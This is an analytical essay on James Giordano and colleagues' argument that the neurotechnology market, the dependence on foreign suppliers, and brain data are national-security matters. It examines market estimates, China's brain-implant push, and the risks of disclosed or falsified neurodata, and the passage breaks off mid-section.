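# James Giordano and colleagues on the neurobioeconomy and national security

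## What the authors mean by the neurobioeconomy

The neurobioeconomy is the part of the economy based on neuroscience and neurotechnology, including brain implants, psychiatric drugs, scanners, headbands that record sleep, and the research behind them. Joseph DeFranco, Maureen Rhemann and James Giordano describe it in "The Emerging Neurobioeconomy: Implications for National Security", a 2020 article in *Health Security*. They argue that the growing world market in these goods is a matter of national security, because a country that leads in it gains power over other countries and can use it without sending soldiers.

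The article appeared in the journal's July/August issue on the bioeconomy, meaning economic activity based on the life sciences and biotechnology. Warmbrod, Trotochaud and Gronvall, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, introduced the issue in *Shaping the US Bioeconomy for Future Economic Development and Sustainability* (2020). DeFranco and Giordano came to the subject from defence and medical ethics. In January 2020, when they and DiEuliis published a companion paper, *Redefining Neuroweapons*, DeFranco was a fellow at US Special Operations Command. Giordano was a professor of neurology and biochemistry at Georgetown University Medical Center, where he also headed the Neuroethics Studies Program. He has kept writing for defence readers. The *Research and Commentary* page of the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University lists an article and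 an interview of his from August and September 2026.

*The Emerging Neurobioeconomy* (2020), a short notice from Georgetown University, describes the article as covering the market's growth, the ethical and security problems peculiar to that market, examples from the conduct of particular states and from commercial products, and a method for assessing and reducing the risks.

The authors shorten "neuroscience and neurotechnology" to neuroS/T, meaning tools that assess or affect the nervous system. Giordano gives nearly the same definition in *Neurotechnological Progress*, referring to "methods and devices". For example, electroencephalography (EEG) assesses the brain by recording its electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a deep brain stimulator affects the brain by sending current into it through implanted electrodes. The word "methods" covers much besides machinery, and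 in the companion paper DeFranco and colleagues also treat chemicals, toxins and gene editing as neuroS/T.

Much of this is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military or hostile purposes. The companion paper gives the example of nanolipoproteins, tiny particles that can carry a drug or a gene-editing molecule to a chosen place in the brain. A hospital could use them for treatment, but an attacker could load them with something harmful, and investigators would struggle to detect them because they resemble molecules that the body makes itself. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, write that civilian neuroscience research has run ahead of the military's, unlike the internet, which began as a military project and passed into civilian hands. If they are right, a government that wants military brain technology will find much of it in commercial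 firms and university laboratories, which gives security analysts a reason to look at markets.

Non-kinetic action is hostile action that works through markets, data or influence rather than physical force. DeFranco, DiEuliis and colleagues (2020) give China's buying-up of media and industrial companies as an example. The companion paper also separates "soft" weapons from "hard" ones. A state uses neuroS/T as a soft weapon when its research and products win it economic and social power in world markets, and as a hard weapon when it improves its own troops' abilities or impairs an enemy's thinking, mood or behaviour. The 2020 article is mostly about soft weapons, so its claim is more unusual than a warning about mind-altering agents, because the "weapon" may be a profitable and legal medical company.

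DeFranco, Rhemann and Giordano name four markets in which a lead brings such power: biomedical, bioengineering, wellness and lifestyle, and defence. The biomedical market includes deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. A fair example of bioengineering is the Swiss brain-spine interface described in the Centre for Future Generations' *Wired for the Future*, which restores communication between the brain and the part of the spinal cord that produces walking. In wellness and lifestyle, the US startup Neurable has tried to sell headphones with built-in EEG as a fitness tracker for the brain, according to *Neurotechnology* (2025), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi. An everyday product in the defence market is the Automated Neuropsychological Assessment Metrics, a computerised test of thinking and reaction that the US military has long used. Giordano's August 2026 article, listed by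 INSS, discusses the decision to replace it.

### Where the boundary lies

The authors treat the neurobioeconomy as one part of the bioeconomy, which also includes crops, biofuels, vaccines and industrial microbes. This classification requires a broad definition of "bioeconomy" that covers whatever depends on knowledge of living things. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Brain Science is the Foundation of the Brain Economy Transformation* defines the bioeconomy more narrowly, as products and processes derived from biological resources such as plants and microorganisms. That definition would exclude a brain implant made of metal and electronics.

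Shared tools make the neurobioeconomy even harder to separate from the rest of the bioeconomy. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, had this difficulty describing the bioeconomy as a single sector, because a technique such as the gene editor CRISPR has selective uses but affects many industries at once. A laboratory may use the same editing kit on a neuron and on a soybean, and nobody can say how much of the kit's price to count as part of the neurobioeconomy.

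Brain capital, which could be mistaken for a synonym of the neurobioeconomy, is a population's brain health and brain skills, such as creativity and cognitive flexibility, considered as an economic asset. The neurobioeconomy consists of things that firms make and sell. A good school adds to brain capital without selling neurotechnology, while a brain-controlled weapon would add to the neurobioeconomy without changing the population's brain health. An effective treatment for depression adds to both, because a firm sells it and it helps workers recover. Brain Capital Platform's *Brain Lens Investing* (2025) argues that the financial system overlooks brain capital because there are no good measures of it. The neurobioeconomy, if anything, has too many measures.

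The two literatures overlap on security. A paper from the Euro-Mediterranean Economists Association ties brain capital to national defence, and covers neuroweapons, enhancement through brain-computer interfaces (devices that record brain activity to control a machine, stimulate the brain, or do both) and a "Neuroshield" against disinformation. It still starts from the condition of a country's own citizens, whereas DeFranco, Rhemann and Giordano start from who owns and supplies the technology.

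Antidepressants belong to the neurobioeconomy as Giordano and colleagues define it, because they affect the nervous system and the definition of neuroS/T includes chemicals. Many analysts of neurotechnology would leave them out. For example, *Unveiling the Neurotechnology Landscape* (Hain, Jurowetzki and colleagues, 2023), a study for the UN's scientific and cultural agency UNESCO, excluded patents that concern only pharmaceuticals.

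A sleep-tracking headband counts as part of the neurobioeconomy if it reads brain waves, and Hain and colleagues list "sleep optimization" among their groups of patents. A wristband that infers sleep from movement and pulse has the same customers and purpose but doesn't measure neural signals, so on a strict reading it doesn't count. The authors' "wellness and lifestyle" market doesn't make clear whether such a wristband belongs.

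The neuromorphic chip, a computer processor whose circuits imitate neurons, is the hardest case to classify. Giordano's definition excludes it because it neither assesses nor affects the nervous system. UNESCO's definition includes it by adding the verb "emulate". Security officials have also taken an interest in the technology. *Cyberbiosecurity*, an article on protecting the bioeconomy, describes a series of workshops that the US National Academies ran on behalf of the FBI between 2014 and 2016, the first of which singled out neuromorphic computing.

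That verb changes which organisations appear to lead the field. In the UNESCO study, computer technology is the largest field of neurotechnology patents, ahead of medical technology, and the organisations with the most patents include IBM (126), Fujitsu (78), Microsoft (76), Samsung (72) and Intel (64). Few people would call these brain companies. An official who used the UNESCO list to decide which firms to protect from foreign buyers would end up protecting computer companies.

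### How large the market is

Estimates of the market's size vary for the same reason. Most come from firms that sell market reports, and each firm defines the market differently. Neurotech Reports (2020), a trade publisher, estimated worldwide sales of neurotechnology products at $9.1 billion in the year the article appeared. Its later edition, *The Market for Neurotechnology*, divides the field into neuroprosthetics (mainly cochlear implants), neuromodulation, neurorehabilitation and neurosensing, and excludes drugs. DelveInsight's *Neurotechnology Market Insights, Competitive Landscape, and Market Forecast* (2026) and Fortune Business Insights also concentrate on techniques and devices. The Business Research Company sells both a *Neurotechnology Global Market Report* and a *Neuroscience Global Market Report*. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) gives a total for products based on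 neuroscience. An article in the magazine Fortune (2017) also includes every business that could benefit from brain-related technology. Deloitte, the consultancy, counts the diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders, including psychotherapy.

| Source | What it counts | Year | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotech Reports | Neurotechnology products | 2022 | 9.8 |
| The Business Research Company | "Neurotechnology" | 2024 | 15.4 |
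| DelveInsight | Neurotechnology, mostly stimulation devices | 2025 | 17.2 |
| Fortune Business Insights | Neurotechnology techniques and devices | 2026 (projected) | 19.2 |
| Stanford Emerging Technology Review | Products based on neuroscience | 2021 | 32 |
| The Business Research Company | "Neuroscience" | 2024 | 35.5 |
| Fortune | All business that brain technology could benefit | 2017 | over 150 |
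| Deloitte | Diagnosis and treatment of brain disorders | 2022 | 612 |

The largest and smallest figures are both for 2022, so growth cannot explain why one is about sixty times the other. Deloitte's total consists of $441 billion for therapy services, about $159 billion for drugs, $7.9 billion for diagnostics and $3.6 billion for digital health. Nearly three quarters of the "global neuroscience market" is therefore the work of psychiatrists, psychologists, nurses and counsellors. Deloitte has no category for implanted stimulators, although DelveInsight attributes 58% of the neurotechnology market to stimulation devices, so the largest figure does not simply include the smaller ones.

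None of these totals fits the authors' definition. The definition includes drugs, which the estimates of $10 billion to $20 billion leave out, and it covers tools, so a total made up mostly of talking therapy is a poor match. Deloitte's figures for drugs, diagnostics and digital health add up to about $170 billion for 2022. Adding the device makers brings a reasonable guess for the neurobioeconomy, as the authors define it, to somewhat under $200 billion, of which roughly nine tenths would be pharmaceuticals.

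The word "emerging" in the article's title implies fast growth, but the record of past forecasts is a reason for caution. Neurotech Reports expected the market to grow from $7.6 billion in 2016 to as much as $12 billion in 2020, as Fortune reported at the time. In 2020 the publisher estimated the market at $9.1 billion and forecast growth of 13% a year, which would have brought it to nearly $12 billion in 2022. Its figure for 2022 was $9.8 billion, though the pandemic may explain part of that shortfall. The publisher's numbers imply growth of a little over 4% a year from 2016 to 2022, which is respectable for a medical industry but well short of a boom. Current forecasts also differ widely. From almost the same starting point in 2025, Fortune Business Insights expects the market to reach $33 billion by 2034, while DelveInsight expects $57 billion.

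Investment has grown much faster than sales. Hain and colleagues found that private funding of neurotechnology companies rose 22-fold between 2010 and 2020, to $7.3 billion in the final year and $33.2 billion in total, which Drexel University says went to 1,200 companies. Public funding is much smaller. ICO's *Annex A*, from the UK's data protection regulator, puts US government investment at about $300 million a year between 2013 and 2023. These sums reflect what investors hope for, and Centre for Future Generations' *Neurotech Market Atlas* reports that funding for consumer devices still far outpaces revenue. Investment is nonetheless better evidence than sales for the authors' argument, because a state that wanted influence over a young industry would buy in before sales grew.

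### Why size is a weak guide to security

A big market matters to a country's security if losing it would hurt the country. The National Academies' *Safeguarding the Bioeconomy* (2020) explains that a nation that cannot sustain an economically vital industry may be open to coercion or monopoly prices from foreign suppliers. This argument holds only if the industry is vital and the foreign supplier is hard to replace, and a sales total is not evidence of either.

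The size of a market does not show how easily a foreign government could disrupt its supply. Psychotherapy is the largest item in Deloitte's count, but no foreign government could cut it off, because local people mostly deliver it to local patients. The regional figures don't measure dependence on foreign suppliers either. Deloitte finds that North America accounts for more than half of the revenue and Europe for about a quarter, but these shares reflect where treatment is paid for and would be the same if every pill and electrode came from abroad.

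Patents provide a little more evidence about supply. Hain and colleagues attribute 47% of the neurotechnology applications filed at the leading patent offices between 2000 and 2020 to the United States, 11% to South Korea and 10% to China, though those shares include all the computing patents. On this evidence, American firms were more suppliers than dependants in 2020, so the authors' concern has to be that the United States could lose its lead, or that it depends on others for particular products and components.

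Implants are the most persuasive example of such a product. *Proceedings of the Ninth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes "bioeconomic dependencies" that advances in these devices have created between richer and poorer countries. A patient with a stimulator may need its maker for replacement batteries, software and repairs as long as the device stays in the body, and changing supplier can mean another operation. Sales of all stimulation devices came to about $10 billion in 2025, according to DelveInsight, less than the $27 billion Deloitte counts for multiple sclerosis drugs alone in 2022.

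## Foreign investment and supply chains as sources of power

A foreign government gains power from patients' dependence on an implant maker only if it can direct the company and has a reason to do so. Giordano and DiEuliis (2021), in *Emerging Neuroscience and Technology (NeuroS/T)*, fill in the missing steps, in a chapter that refers readers to the 2020 article. Together with the National Academies' warning about monopoly prices, their argument runs as follows:

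1. A country with a large share of the neurotechnology market gains power over prices, over access to the products, and over the standards that other countries follow.
2. Some states coordinate government, universities and firms so closely that they can use commercial strength for state aims.
3. They can do so without committing an act of war.
4. Ownership of neurotechnology firms, and dependence on foreign suppliers, are therefore matters of national security.

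Giordano and DiEuliis emphasize standards most. By their count, only 10 of the 41 governments with a bioeconomy strategy in 2018 included brain science in it. They argue that a country that invests while the others hold back could earn a great deal and then direct the ethical, technical and legal standards for everyone. But their ten include the United States, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea and Australia as well as China, so if early investors do set the standards, most of those setting them will be the United States or its allies.

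Giordano and DiEuliis use Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, as an example. Musk wants to offer the implant to anyone, sick or healthy, but they doubt that surgeons in the United States, Europe, Japan or Australia would operate on healthy people. Countries with different ethical views might welcome the operation, and would then gain the customers and the influence. So far Neuralink has taken the medical route, so the example remains a guess about a future market in enhancement surgery. According to Neurotech Reports' *Government strategy is shaping the global brain computer interface race*, the company has expanded its human trials to four countries, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given it special designations for restoring speech and vision.

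### China's early lead in implants

China has since done much of what Giordano and DiEuliis expected of an early investor. In a July 2025 strategy for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), its government made them a "future industry" alongside quantum technology and 6G and promised much greater capacity for innovation by 2030. In March 2026 its regulator approved an implanted BCI for commercial use. The staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, describe both events in *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (September 2026). They call the approval a world first and warn that the United States, which has no implanted BCI on sale, could lose its lead.

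Whether it was a first depends on what counts as a BCI. The staff's definition is broad enough to include deep brain stimulators, which American surgeons have implanted for decades. The Chinese device belongs to a newer class. It is meant to restore hand movement, according to Axios' *Brain implants fuel U.S.-China bioscience rivalry* (2026).

The market for such devices is also tiny. China Briefing's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry*, using figures from the consultancy CCID, puts the country's BCI industry at about $446 million in 2024, with 82% in devices that need no surgery. That leaves about $80 million for implants, which is under 1% of DelveInsight's estimate for stimulation devices worldwide and too little to give China any power over prices.

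The lead may not last either. Martin Schüttler, whose company CorTec develops implants, told The Debrief that China was likely to win the race, but its young companies might struggle to show that their devices hold up over the long term, because such testing can't be rushed. The commission's staff say that many implants fail after the first year because of weakening signals or mechanical faults.

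A country could influence standards without large sales. In *Neurotechnology and international security*, Kosal and Putney predict that China will adopt BCIs earlier than the United States, and warn that late adopters will be unable to set international norms for their use, especially in war. Florian Solzbacher, a co-founder of the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, also told The Debrief that the leading nations would likely set the standards. Solzbacher and Schüttler both compete with Chinese firms and would benefit from more Western support, which is a reason to discount their alarm a little. The argument that early adopters will set the standards also has a gap, because an approval in Beijing applies to Chinese hospitals, and the FDA can still demand its own evidence before an American receives the same implant. The Chinese government has published ethical guidelines and a definition of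 BCIs, but foreign regulators can ignore both.

China's power over access is easier to see, and it comes from its own market. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Links in Healthcare* (2020) describes high barriers to foreign healthcare firms in China, while China gained talent, technology and data from the openness of the American market. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reports that local-production rules still favour domestic firms. A Western implant maker that wants Chinese patients may have to accept the government's terms. China has this leverage over the firm because of its large population, and would have it without any lead in neurotechnology.

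If China can hurt other countries by withholding supplies, drugs are a more likely means than implants. Drugs dominate the neurobioeconomy as Giordano and colleagues define it, and MERICS notes that China is the world's largest exporter of active pharmaceutical ingredients. That ranking covers medicines of every kind, so it doesn't show how many antidepressants or epilepsy drugs depend on Chinese ingredients. Researchers should find out, because this dependence matters more to most patients than who approved the first implant.

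The commission's staff blame the American delay mostly on domestic causes. Funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the main federal programme for neurobiology, has fallen by about half in three years. At least six federal bodies fund or regulate BCIs without shared milestones. The FDA can take 12 to 18 months to review a new kind of invasive implant, and Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, does not yet cover implanted BCIs. The staff also cite a 5.9% chance of approval for new neurological treatments entering the first phase of trials, but that figure comes from a report on drug development, so it is a poor guide to devices.

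Their recommendations follow from this diagnosis:

- a national office to coordinate federal work on biotechnology;
- a large research programme to make biology more predictable for engineers, which could include digital models of neural circuits;
- a single point of access to biological data for researchers;
- simpler routes through the FDA, a single ethics review for trials that run at several hospitals, and published lists of the faults that hold up applications;
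- a place for BCIs in RAPID, a programme that could cut the wait between FDA approval and national Medicare coverage from about a year to two months.

None of these measures restricts a Chinese company or a foreign investor. Nearly everything the commission's staff propose would make sense even if China had no BCI industry, although the commission's press release calls China's emerging leadership "a strategic risk".

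### How far the state directs Chinese firms

Giordano and his co-authors use the term "triple helix" for the coordination of government, universities and industry. Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff used it in 2000 for relations among the three in general, and such relations exist in the United States too. The commission's staff credit the defence research agency DARPA and the National Institutes of Health with driving American BCI research for two decades. Hensing and Schlecht (2025), in *Action Potentials*, find military bodies deeply involved in neurotechnology in both China and the United States. China's coordination therefore supports the argument only if it is much tighter than America's.

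Published policy gives good reason to think that the Chinese state guides the country's brain-computer interface (BCI) industry. Beijing's municipal government set up NeuCyber, a company that helped to develop the Beinao-1 brain chip, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*. Schüttler pointed out that Chinese authorities defined how insurers would pay for implanted BCIs months before Neuracle, a Chinese manufacturer, received market approval. An American manufacturer would have to win approval first and then wait for insurers' payment terms. A February 2026 TechCrunch article, *China's brain-computer interface industry is racing ahead*, lists state-led funds among the industry's investors. *Key Takeaways Bibliometric Analysis of China's Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, from Georgetown's Center for Security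 and Emerging Technology, concludes that universities, laboratories and companies are carrying out state plans for advanced BCIs, and that many of the researchers and funders want to augment healthy minds as well as treat disease.

There is less evidence about China's intentions abroad. Defence iQ's *Is neuroscience the future of warfare?*, by a collaborator of DeFranco and DiEuliis, says the Chinese government has "explicitly stated" a goal of major market shares in the brain sciences, with leadership of the field by 2030, but cites no document. The commission's staff summarise the July 2025 strategy as having a different goal, which is innovation and a secure, reliable industry at home by 2030. Other official statements are more ambitious. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that recent five-year plans aim to make China a biotechnology "superpower". These plans are evidence that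 China wants to lead, as most large countries do. The further claim that it would use its lead to punish or pressure foreign customers is the authors' inference from China's political system.

The sums they cite need the same care. Palchik, Chen and Giordano (2018), in a short paper called *Monkey Business?*, put Chinese support for a group of strategic industries at 14 trillion yuan, or $2.16 trillion, over five years. They count four of the seven industries in the previous five-year plan as directly relevant to brain science, but those four include information technology, high-end equipment and new materials, so readers cannot work out from the total how much China spends on brain science.

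The same paper describes the exchange of militarily useful information between Chinese laboratories, companies and government as "almost seamless". Eight years after it appeared online, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025) still use the word "seamless" in *Brain Scanning*. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which encourages civilian and military researchers to work together, makes the description plausible for research, but it remains an assumption for trade, because neither paper gives a case in which the Chinese state told a neurotechnology company to raise a price, refuse a customer or withhold a part for political reasons.

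### Pressure short of war

The claim that states can use commercial power without starting a war comes mainly from *Emerging Technologies for Disruptive Effects in Non-kinetic Engagements* (2019), by DeFranco, DiEuliis and colleagues. They describe the dilemma a state faces when another state seriously harms it through an action that meets no accepted definition of an act of war. The target has no agreed measure of a proportionate response, so critics can question whatever it does. If it responds with force, it looks like the aggressor, and its opponent can then claim a right to retaliate.

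The dilemma is real for covert sabotage, where the target may not know who acted, but it is weaker for trade and investment. A government can block a foreign purchase of a brain-implant company, or pay for a second source of supplies it fears losing. Neither response involves force or makes the government look like an aggressor.

The idea is also too broad. Giordano and DiEuliis quote a definition of a weapon as "a means of contending against others", and admit that this makes it hard to decide which neurotechnologies count. Under that definition, a Swiss company that wins customers from an American one is using a weapon. To distinguish hostile action from ordinary business, an analyst needs further evidence, such as a threat, a political demand, or a decision that loses the company money and makes sense only as state policy.

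### Research monkeys

Developers of brain implants rely heavily on tests in monkeys, so the whole industry needs a supply of the animals. *Monkey Business?* grew out of a talk by Mu-ming Poo, of China's national brain project, at a meeting of the International Neuroethics Society. Poo said that China's rules on research with macaques and marmosets were less defined and less strict than those in many Western countries, and he expected this to attract foreign neuroscientists. Palchik and his co-authors asked whether the animals and the money would draw research away from other countries, and what those countries would do if the experiments led to valuable treatments that their own rules would have prevented.

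In 2017 the worry was that scientists would go where monkeys were available for research. By September 2026 the commission's staff were reporting a shortage of research primates in the United States, caused by disrupted imports and rising demand. They noted that China has historically been the leading source of primates bred for science.

This is good evidence of dependence. Monkeys breed slowly, so American breeders can't replace lost imports within a year or two, and companies can't begin human trials of an implant without first testing it on animals. The federal government is trying to move away from animal testing, which would reduce the dependence if the new methods work. For now, the staff count the policy as part of the bottleneck.

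The staff's account contains no evidence of coercion. The staff do not accuse China of withholding animals, and they report no demand that the United States had to meet before exports would resume. A government that stopped exports for a reason such as disease control would cause the same shortage as one that meant to slow American laboratories, and the growth in demand was not a hostile act. On this evidence, the shortage was an ordinary disruption that did unusual damage because the United States had relied on imports.

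That still supports part of Giordano and colleagues' case. A government should want a second source of research monkeys whether or not it suspects China of anything. But none of the estimates of the neurotechnology market include monkeys, so an official who followed market shares would have missed this dependence. The staff's recommendations don't address it either, since none would increase the supply.

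### Scientists who move to China

DiEuliis and Giordano apply the argument to people in *Brain Scanning*, which the US National Defense University published in June 2025. They argue that scientists who leave the United States for China, or who work with Chinese institutions remotely, speed up China's development of dual-use technology and help it get around export controls. Some go because they are disillusioned with American funding and promotion, some because Chinese universities offer them more, and some because they are coerced. They recommend better-funded posts in the United States, protected programmes for dual-use research, and stricter checks on foreign partnerships.

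Their more original proposal is to treat scientists' departures as intelligence. If China began recruiting many specialists in neural interfaces and behavioural modelling, they suggest, this might be a sign that its military was about to invest in ways of influencing how opponents think. An interagency task force would look for such patterns by tracking scientists' movements, publications, patents and new affiliations.

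The paper neither counts nor names the scientists who left, so a reader cannot tell how large the "brain drain" in neurotechnology is. The best available data come from CSET's *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, which finds from co-authorship patterns that foreign contributions make up a small and shrinking part of the research. This suggests that China needs foreigners less and less. However, an American who moves to Shenzhen and publishes from a Chinese laboratory may look like a Chinese researcher in such data, so the method could miss the people who worry DiEuliis and Giordano.

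One prominent case is Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist who now runs a BCI laboratory in Shenzhen. A US jury convicted him in 2021 of lying about his ties to a Chinese talent programme. According to The Debrief's *Convicted Harvard scientist rebuilds career in China*, his team is recruiting international researchers for experiments on rhesus monkeys, much as Poo predicted. His case is weak evidence about scientists in general, because the conviction had already wrecked his American career.

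### What foreign investors have gained

None of the examples of foreign investment in *Monkey Business?* involve neurotechnology companies. Palchik and colleagues mention a Shanghai property developer's plan for a $1 billion research centre in San Francisco and a Shanghai biotechnology company's purchase of Harbour Antibodies, a Dutch firm with a base in Massachusetts. They report that $3.2 billion of Chinese direct investment had gone into American health products, drugs and biotechnology since 1990, an average of a little over $120 million a year across the three industries.

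A later deal fits the argument better. In February 2025 the Saudi-backed development project NEOM took a stake in Paradromics, a leading American implant developer that competes with Neuralink, in what Neurotech Reports calls a strategic investment. Three months later Paradromics completed its first human implant at the University of Michigan, so the clinical work had stayed in the United States. If anything, the country gained from the deal, because a foreign investor helped to pay for research in an American hospital.

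BrainCo, which started at Harvard in 2015 and makes headbands that record brain waves, is the more worrying case. The news outlet Hunterbrook reports in *The “Harvard” Startup That Became A “Little Dragon” in China* that the Chinese government and entities linked to it quietly funded the company, and that in 2024 it signed a cooperation agreement with Huawei, the Chinese technology firm under US sanctions. Hunterbrook's Sam Koppelman, quoted in BroBible's *China Accused Of Stealing Brain Data From Several Top Athletes*, said that BrainCo had largely shut its American operation and moved to China, where it was going public at a valuation of $1.3 billion. BrainCo has also built its technology into robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Hunterbrook has an investment affiliate, which declared no positions related to the article, and BrainCo dismissed the report as "unsubstantiated speculation",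 according to PlanetF1's *Chinese firm accused of stealing Charles Leclerc brain data*.

If Hunterbrook is right, the investors gained a share in a company that grew out of an American university and now works mainly in China. It is unclear from Koppelman's account whether they caused the move or the company went where it found money and customers. Either way, the United States lost know-how and a promising business, but it did not become dependent on a foreign supplier, because athletes can replace a BrainCo headband with another brand or do without. Hunterbrook's more serious allegation is that BrainCo harvested brain-wave data from schoolchildren and elite athletes.

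## Brain and health data as security assets

In a two-part essay for the defence news site Defence IQ, Giordano, DeFranco and DiEuliis describe several ways a rival state could use brain recordings from schoolchildren or athletes. The first part, *Neurodata & Defence*, sets out the risks. In the second, *Neurodata and Defence*, they argue that a law against discrimination would not be enough to deal with them. The site's author page, *James Giordano*, dates the parts to 14 and 16 April without a year. Georgetown University's notice of the essay, *Neurodata & Defence*, is tagged "Media 2021", so the essay probably appeared in April 2021, about nine months after the *Health Security* article.

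Giordano and colleagues define neurodata as large volumes of information about the brain and the methods for combining, comparing and analysing it. Researchers use it to study how the brain works in finer detail, and to build collections that help describe or predict psychiatric and neurological disorders. The essay opens with a US Army project, announced in February 2020, that analysed raw data from 17 studies. Army scientist Jonathan Touryan explained that most neuroscience experiments use very few participants doing very specific tasks, so the results may not hold for other people. His team devised a common set of labels that lets researchers pool data from different experiments.

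Others use "neurodata" more loosely than Giordano and his co-authors do. The *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) from EBRAINS, a European brain research network, applies the word to any information about the brain and spinal cord that neurotechnology collects, including one night's recording from a sleep headband. For Giordano and his co-authors, such a recording becomes important when someone pools it with many others.

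### The standard of a normal brain

Giordano and colleagues think brain data is special because people regard the brain as the source of the mind. A large collection of this data shows how most brains look and behave, which sets a standard for what is normal. Doctors, employers and officials can then compare individuals with that standard. Someone who differs greatly from it may receive different medical care, lose a job or find that other people treat them differently.

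Much of medicine already works this way. A laboratory judges a blood sample against a range taken from many healthy people, and a result outside the range may lead to treatment or to a pilot losing a licence. An abnormal brain scan, however, might make employers doubt a person's judgement or honesty, which few would do because of high cholesterol. That is a good reason for extra care, but it applies equally to a psychiatrist's notes, which carry the same stigma and contain no brain recording.

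### Disclosure and discrimination

The simplest harm is that an employer withholds a job, or an insurer refuses cover, after learning that someone has a brain disorder or may develop one, even if the person has no symptoms. In 2012 Stephanie Kostiuk proposed a neurological information non-discrimination act (NINA) to prevent this at work. She modelled it on the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), the US law against genetic discrimination in employment and health insurance. Giordano and his co-authors support her proposal.

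Employers have more reason to want such data than they had in 2012. According to CalMatters' *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), brain sensors paired with algorithms can predict when people are most likely to be productive and when they should take a break. A manager could use those predictions to arrange shifts or decide whom to dismiss. *When Thought Becomes Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that American health privacy law generally doesn't apply to neural data. The law covers hospitals and insurers but few gadget companies, so a patient's EEG has more protection in a hospital file than a recording of the same person has on a headband maker's server.

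Other health data can also cause this harm. Genes can reveal a risk of disease before any symptoms, which is why GINA exists, and a list of prescriptions can reveal depression or epilepsy more reliably than a headband. But brain data is often harder to strip of identifying details than other health information, according to the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, so a company that publishes or sells "anonymous" recordings may expose more than it intended.

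Disclosure of someone's brain or health data becomes a security problem when that person holds a sensitive post. The security firm Recorded Future's 2026 assessment, *Emerging Threats to Neurotechnology*, warns that criminals could threaten to show a victim's brain or alcohol data to family or colleagues. A foreign intelligence service could make the same threat to an official. NINA would help a little by removing the official's fear of dismissal, but the fear of embarrassment would remain.

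### Altered records

Giordano and colleagues' more original worry is that an adversary might change the data instead of revealing it. They call a record "faked good" if it makes a person with a real condition look healthy, and "faked bad" if it makes a healthy person appear to show signs of a disorder or of a tendency towards one.

A hypothetical candidate, Maria, applies for an intelligence post that requires a security clearance. Her medical file includes a reaction test on which healthy people her age average 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 40. Maria's true result is 310. An intruder changes it to 400, two and a half standard deviations slower than average, and adds a note about possible early neurological disease. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one healthy person in a hundred would be that slow. The reviewer refuses the clearance, and the agency loses a capable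 recruit without learning that her file was altered.

The intruder could also hide a real illness. If Maria scored 400 because of an illness that affects her judgement, changing the score to 310 would put her in a post where her mistakes could endanger others.

If Maria had applied to an ordinary company, NINA would forbid it to reject her because of the score, true or false. The authors hope this would deter intruders, who would gain little by altering the score. They doubt that the law would fully cover clearances, because an agency may have a legitimate reason to ask about a candidate's neurological and psychiatric health. Congress could extend the ban to clearances, which would make altering scores pointless, but the agency would then have to ignore a real illness that made Maria unfit for the work.

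Repeating the test would protect Maria better than NINA would. A second score of 310 would expose the false one within an hour. A forged prediction is harder to disprove, because a person who may fall ill in ten years has no symptoms now. Brain data is most dangerous when used to forge predictions, since a false warning about someone's future mental health could affect them for years. Some false genetic results could do the same, although a laboratory can disprove those by testing a new sample.

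Any medical record can be falsified. A forged heart trace could ground a military pilot as effectively as a forged brain scan. Giordano and colleagues also warn that stolen or altered data could reduce the readiness of military and intelligence forces, and even disrupt public health. An adversary would have to alter a great many files to do that, and a sudden run of abnormal results among healthy recruits would probably make doctors suspicious. Making a few changes to the files of carefully chosen people seems more plausible.

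The armed forces are also creating more data of this kind. Scientists interviewed by Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, warn that AI may be able to monitor a service member's mental state before the military can protect the results from misuse. If commanders relied on such monitoring to decide who was fit for duty, it would be a more direct target for intruders than a medical file, because a false reading could affect those decisions the same day.

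### Biological vulnerabilities

Giordano and his co-authors also claim that adversaries could use neurodata to identify biological vulnerabilities in particular people or groups. They cite no experiment, case or intelligence finding to support this, so for now the claim is speculation. It is their main reason for thinking NINA is insufficient, because a law that restrains employers would do little to deter someone who intends physical harm.

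Giordano and colleagues see the same danger in other biological data. Their example of a rival state's interest is a Russian proposal for "genetic passports", which would direct soldiers with genetic signs of high cognitive performance to particular tasks. Because the proposal concerns the genes of a government's own troops, it is not evidence that anyone wants foreigners' brain recordings. Giordano and colleagues conclude that governments need "digital biosecurity", meaning protection wherever computing and biological information meet.

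### Thefts and misuse so far

Giordano and his co-authors write that hackers have already taken biological data from universities, companies and health systems, all of which also hold neurodata. They give no examples, but the firm Recorded Future lists several thefts of personal and medical records. The 2015 attack on the American health insurer Anthem affected nearly 80 million customers, and a 2018 breach at Singapore's largest healthcare provider affected 1.5 million patients. Recorded Future includes both among the mass thefts of personal data by groups linked to the Chinese government.

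The firm's assessment cites no theft of brain recordings. Its closest example is a June 2026 breach at Glucobit, whose Reframe app helps people drink less. The app applies brain research, but the data it holds was collected without electrodes and covers users' habits, drinking and emotional well-being. Such information could be very useful to a blackmailer.

There is a little more evidence that falsification is technically possible. Recorded Future reports at least one flaw in a consumer brain-wave monitor that would let an attacker remotely disrupt its output and produce incorrect data, but names no attack that used it. Fitness trackers, mostly smartwatches, had 31 recorded vulnerabilities by June 2026, seven of them critical. Recorded Future sells protection against such threats, so its forecast that thefts of brain data will increase deserves some caution, but its list of known incidents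 is restrained.

The better-documented complaints are about companies that obtained brain data from their own customers:

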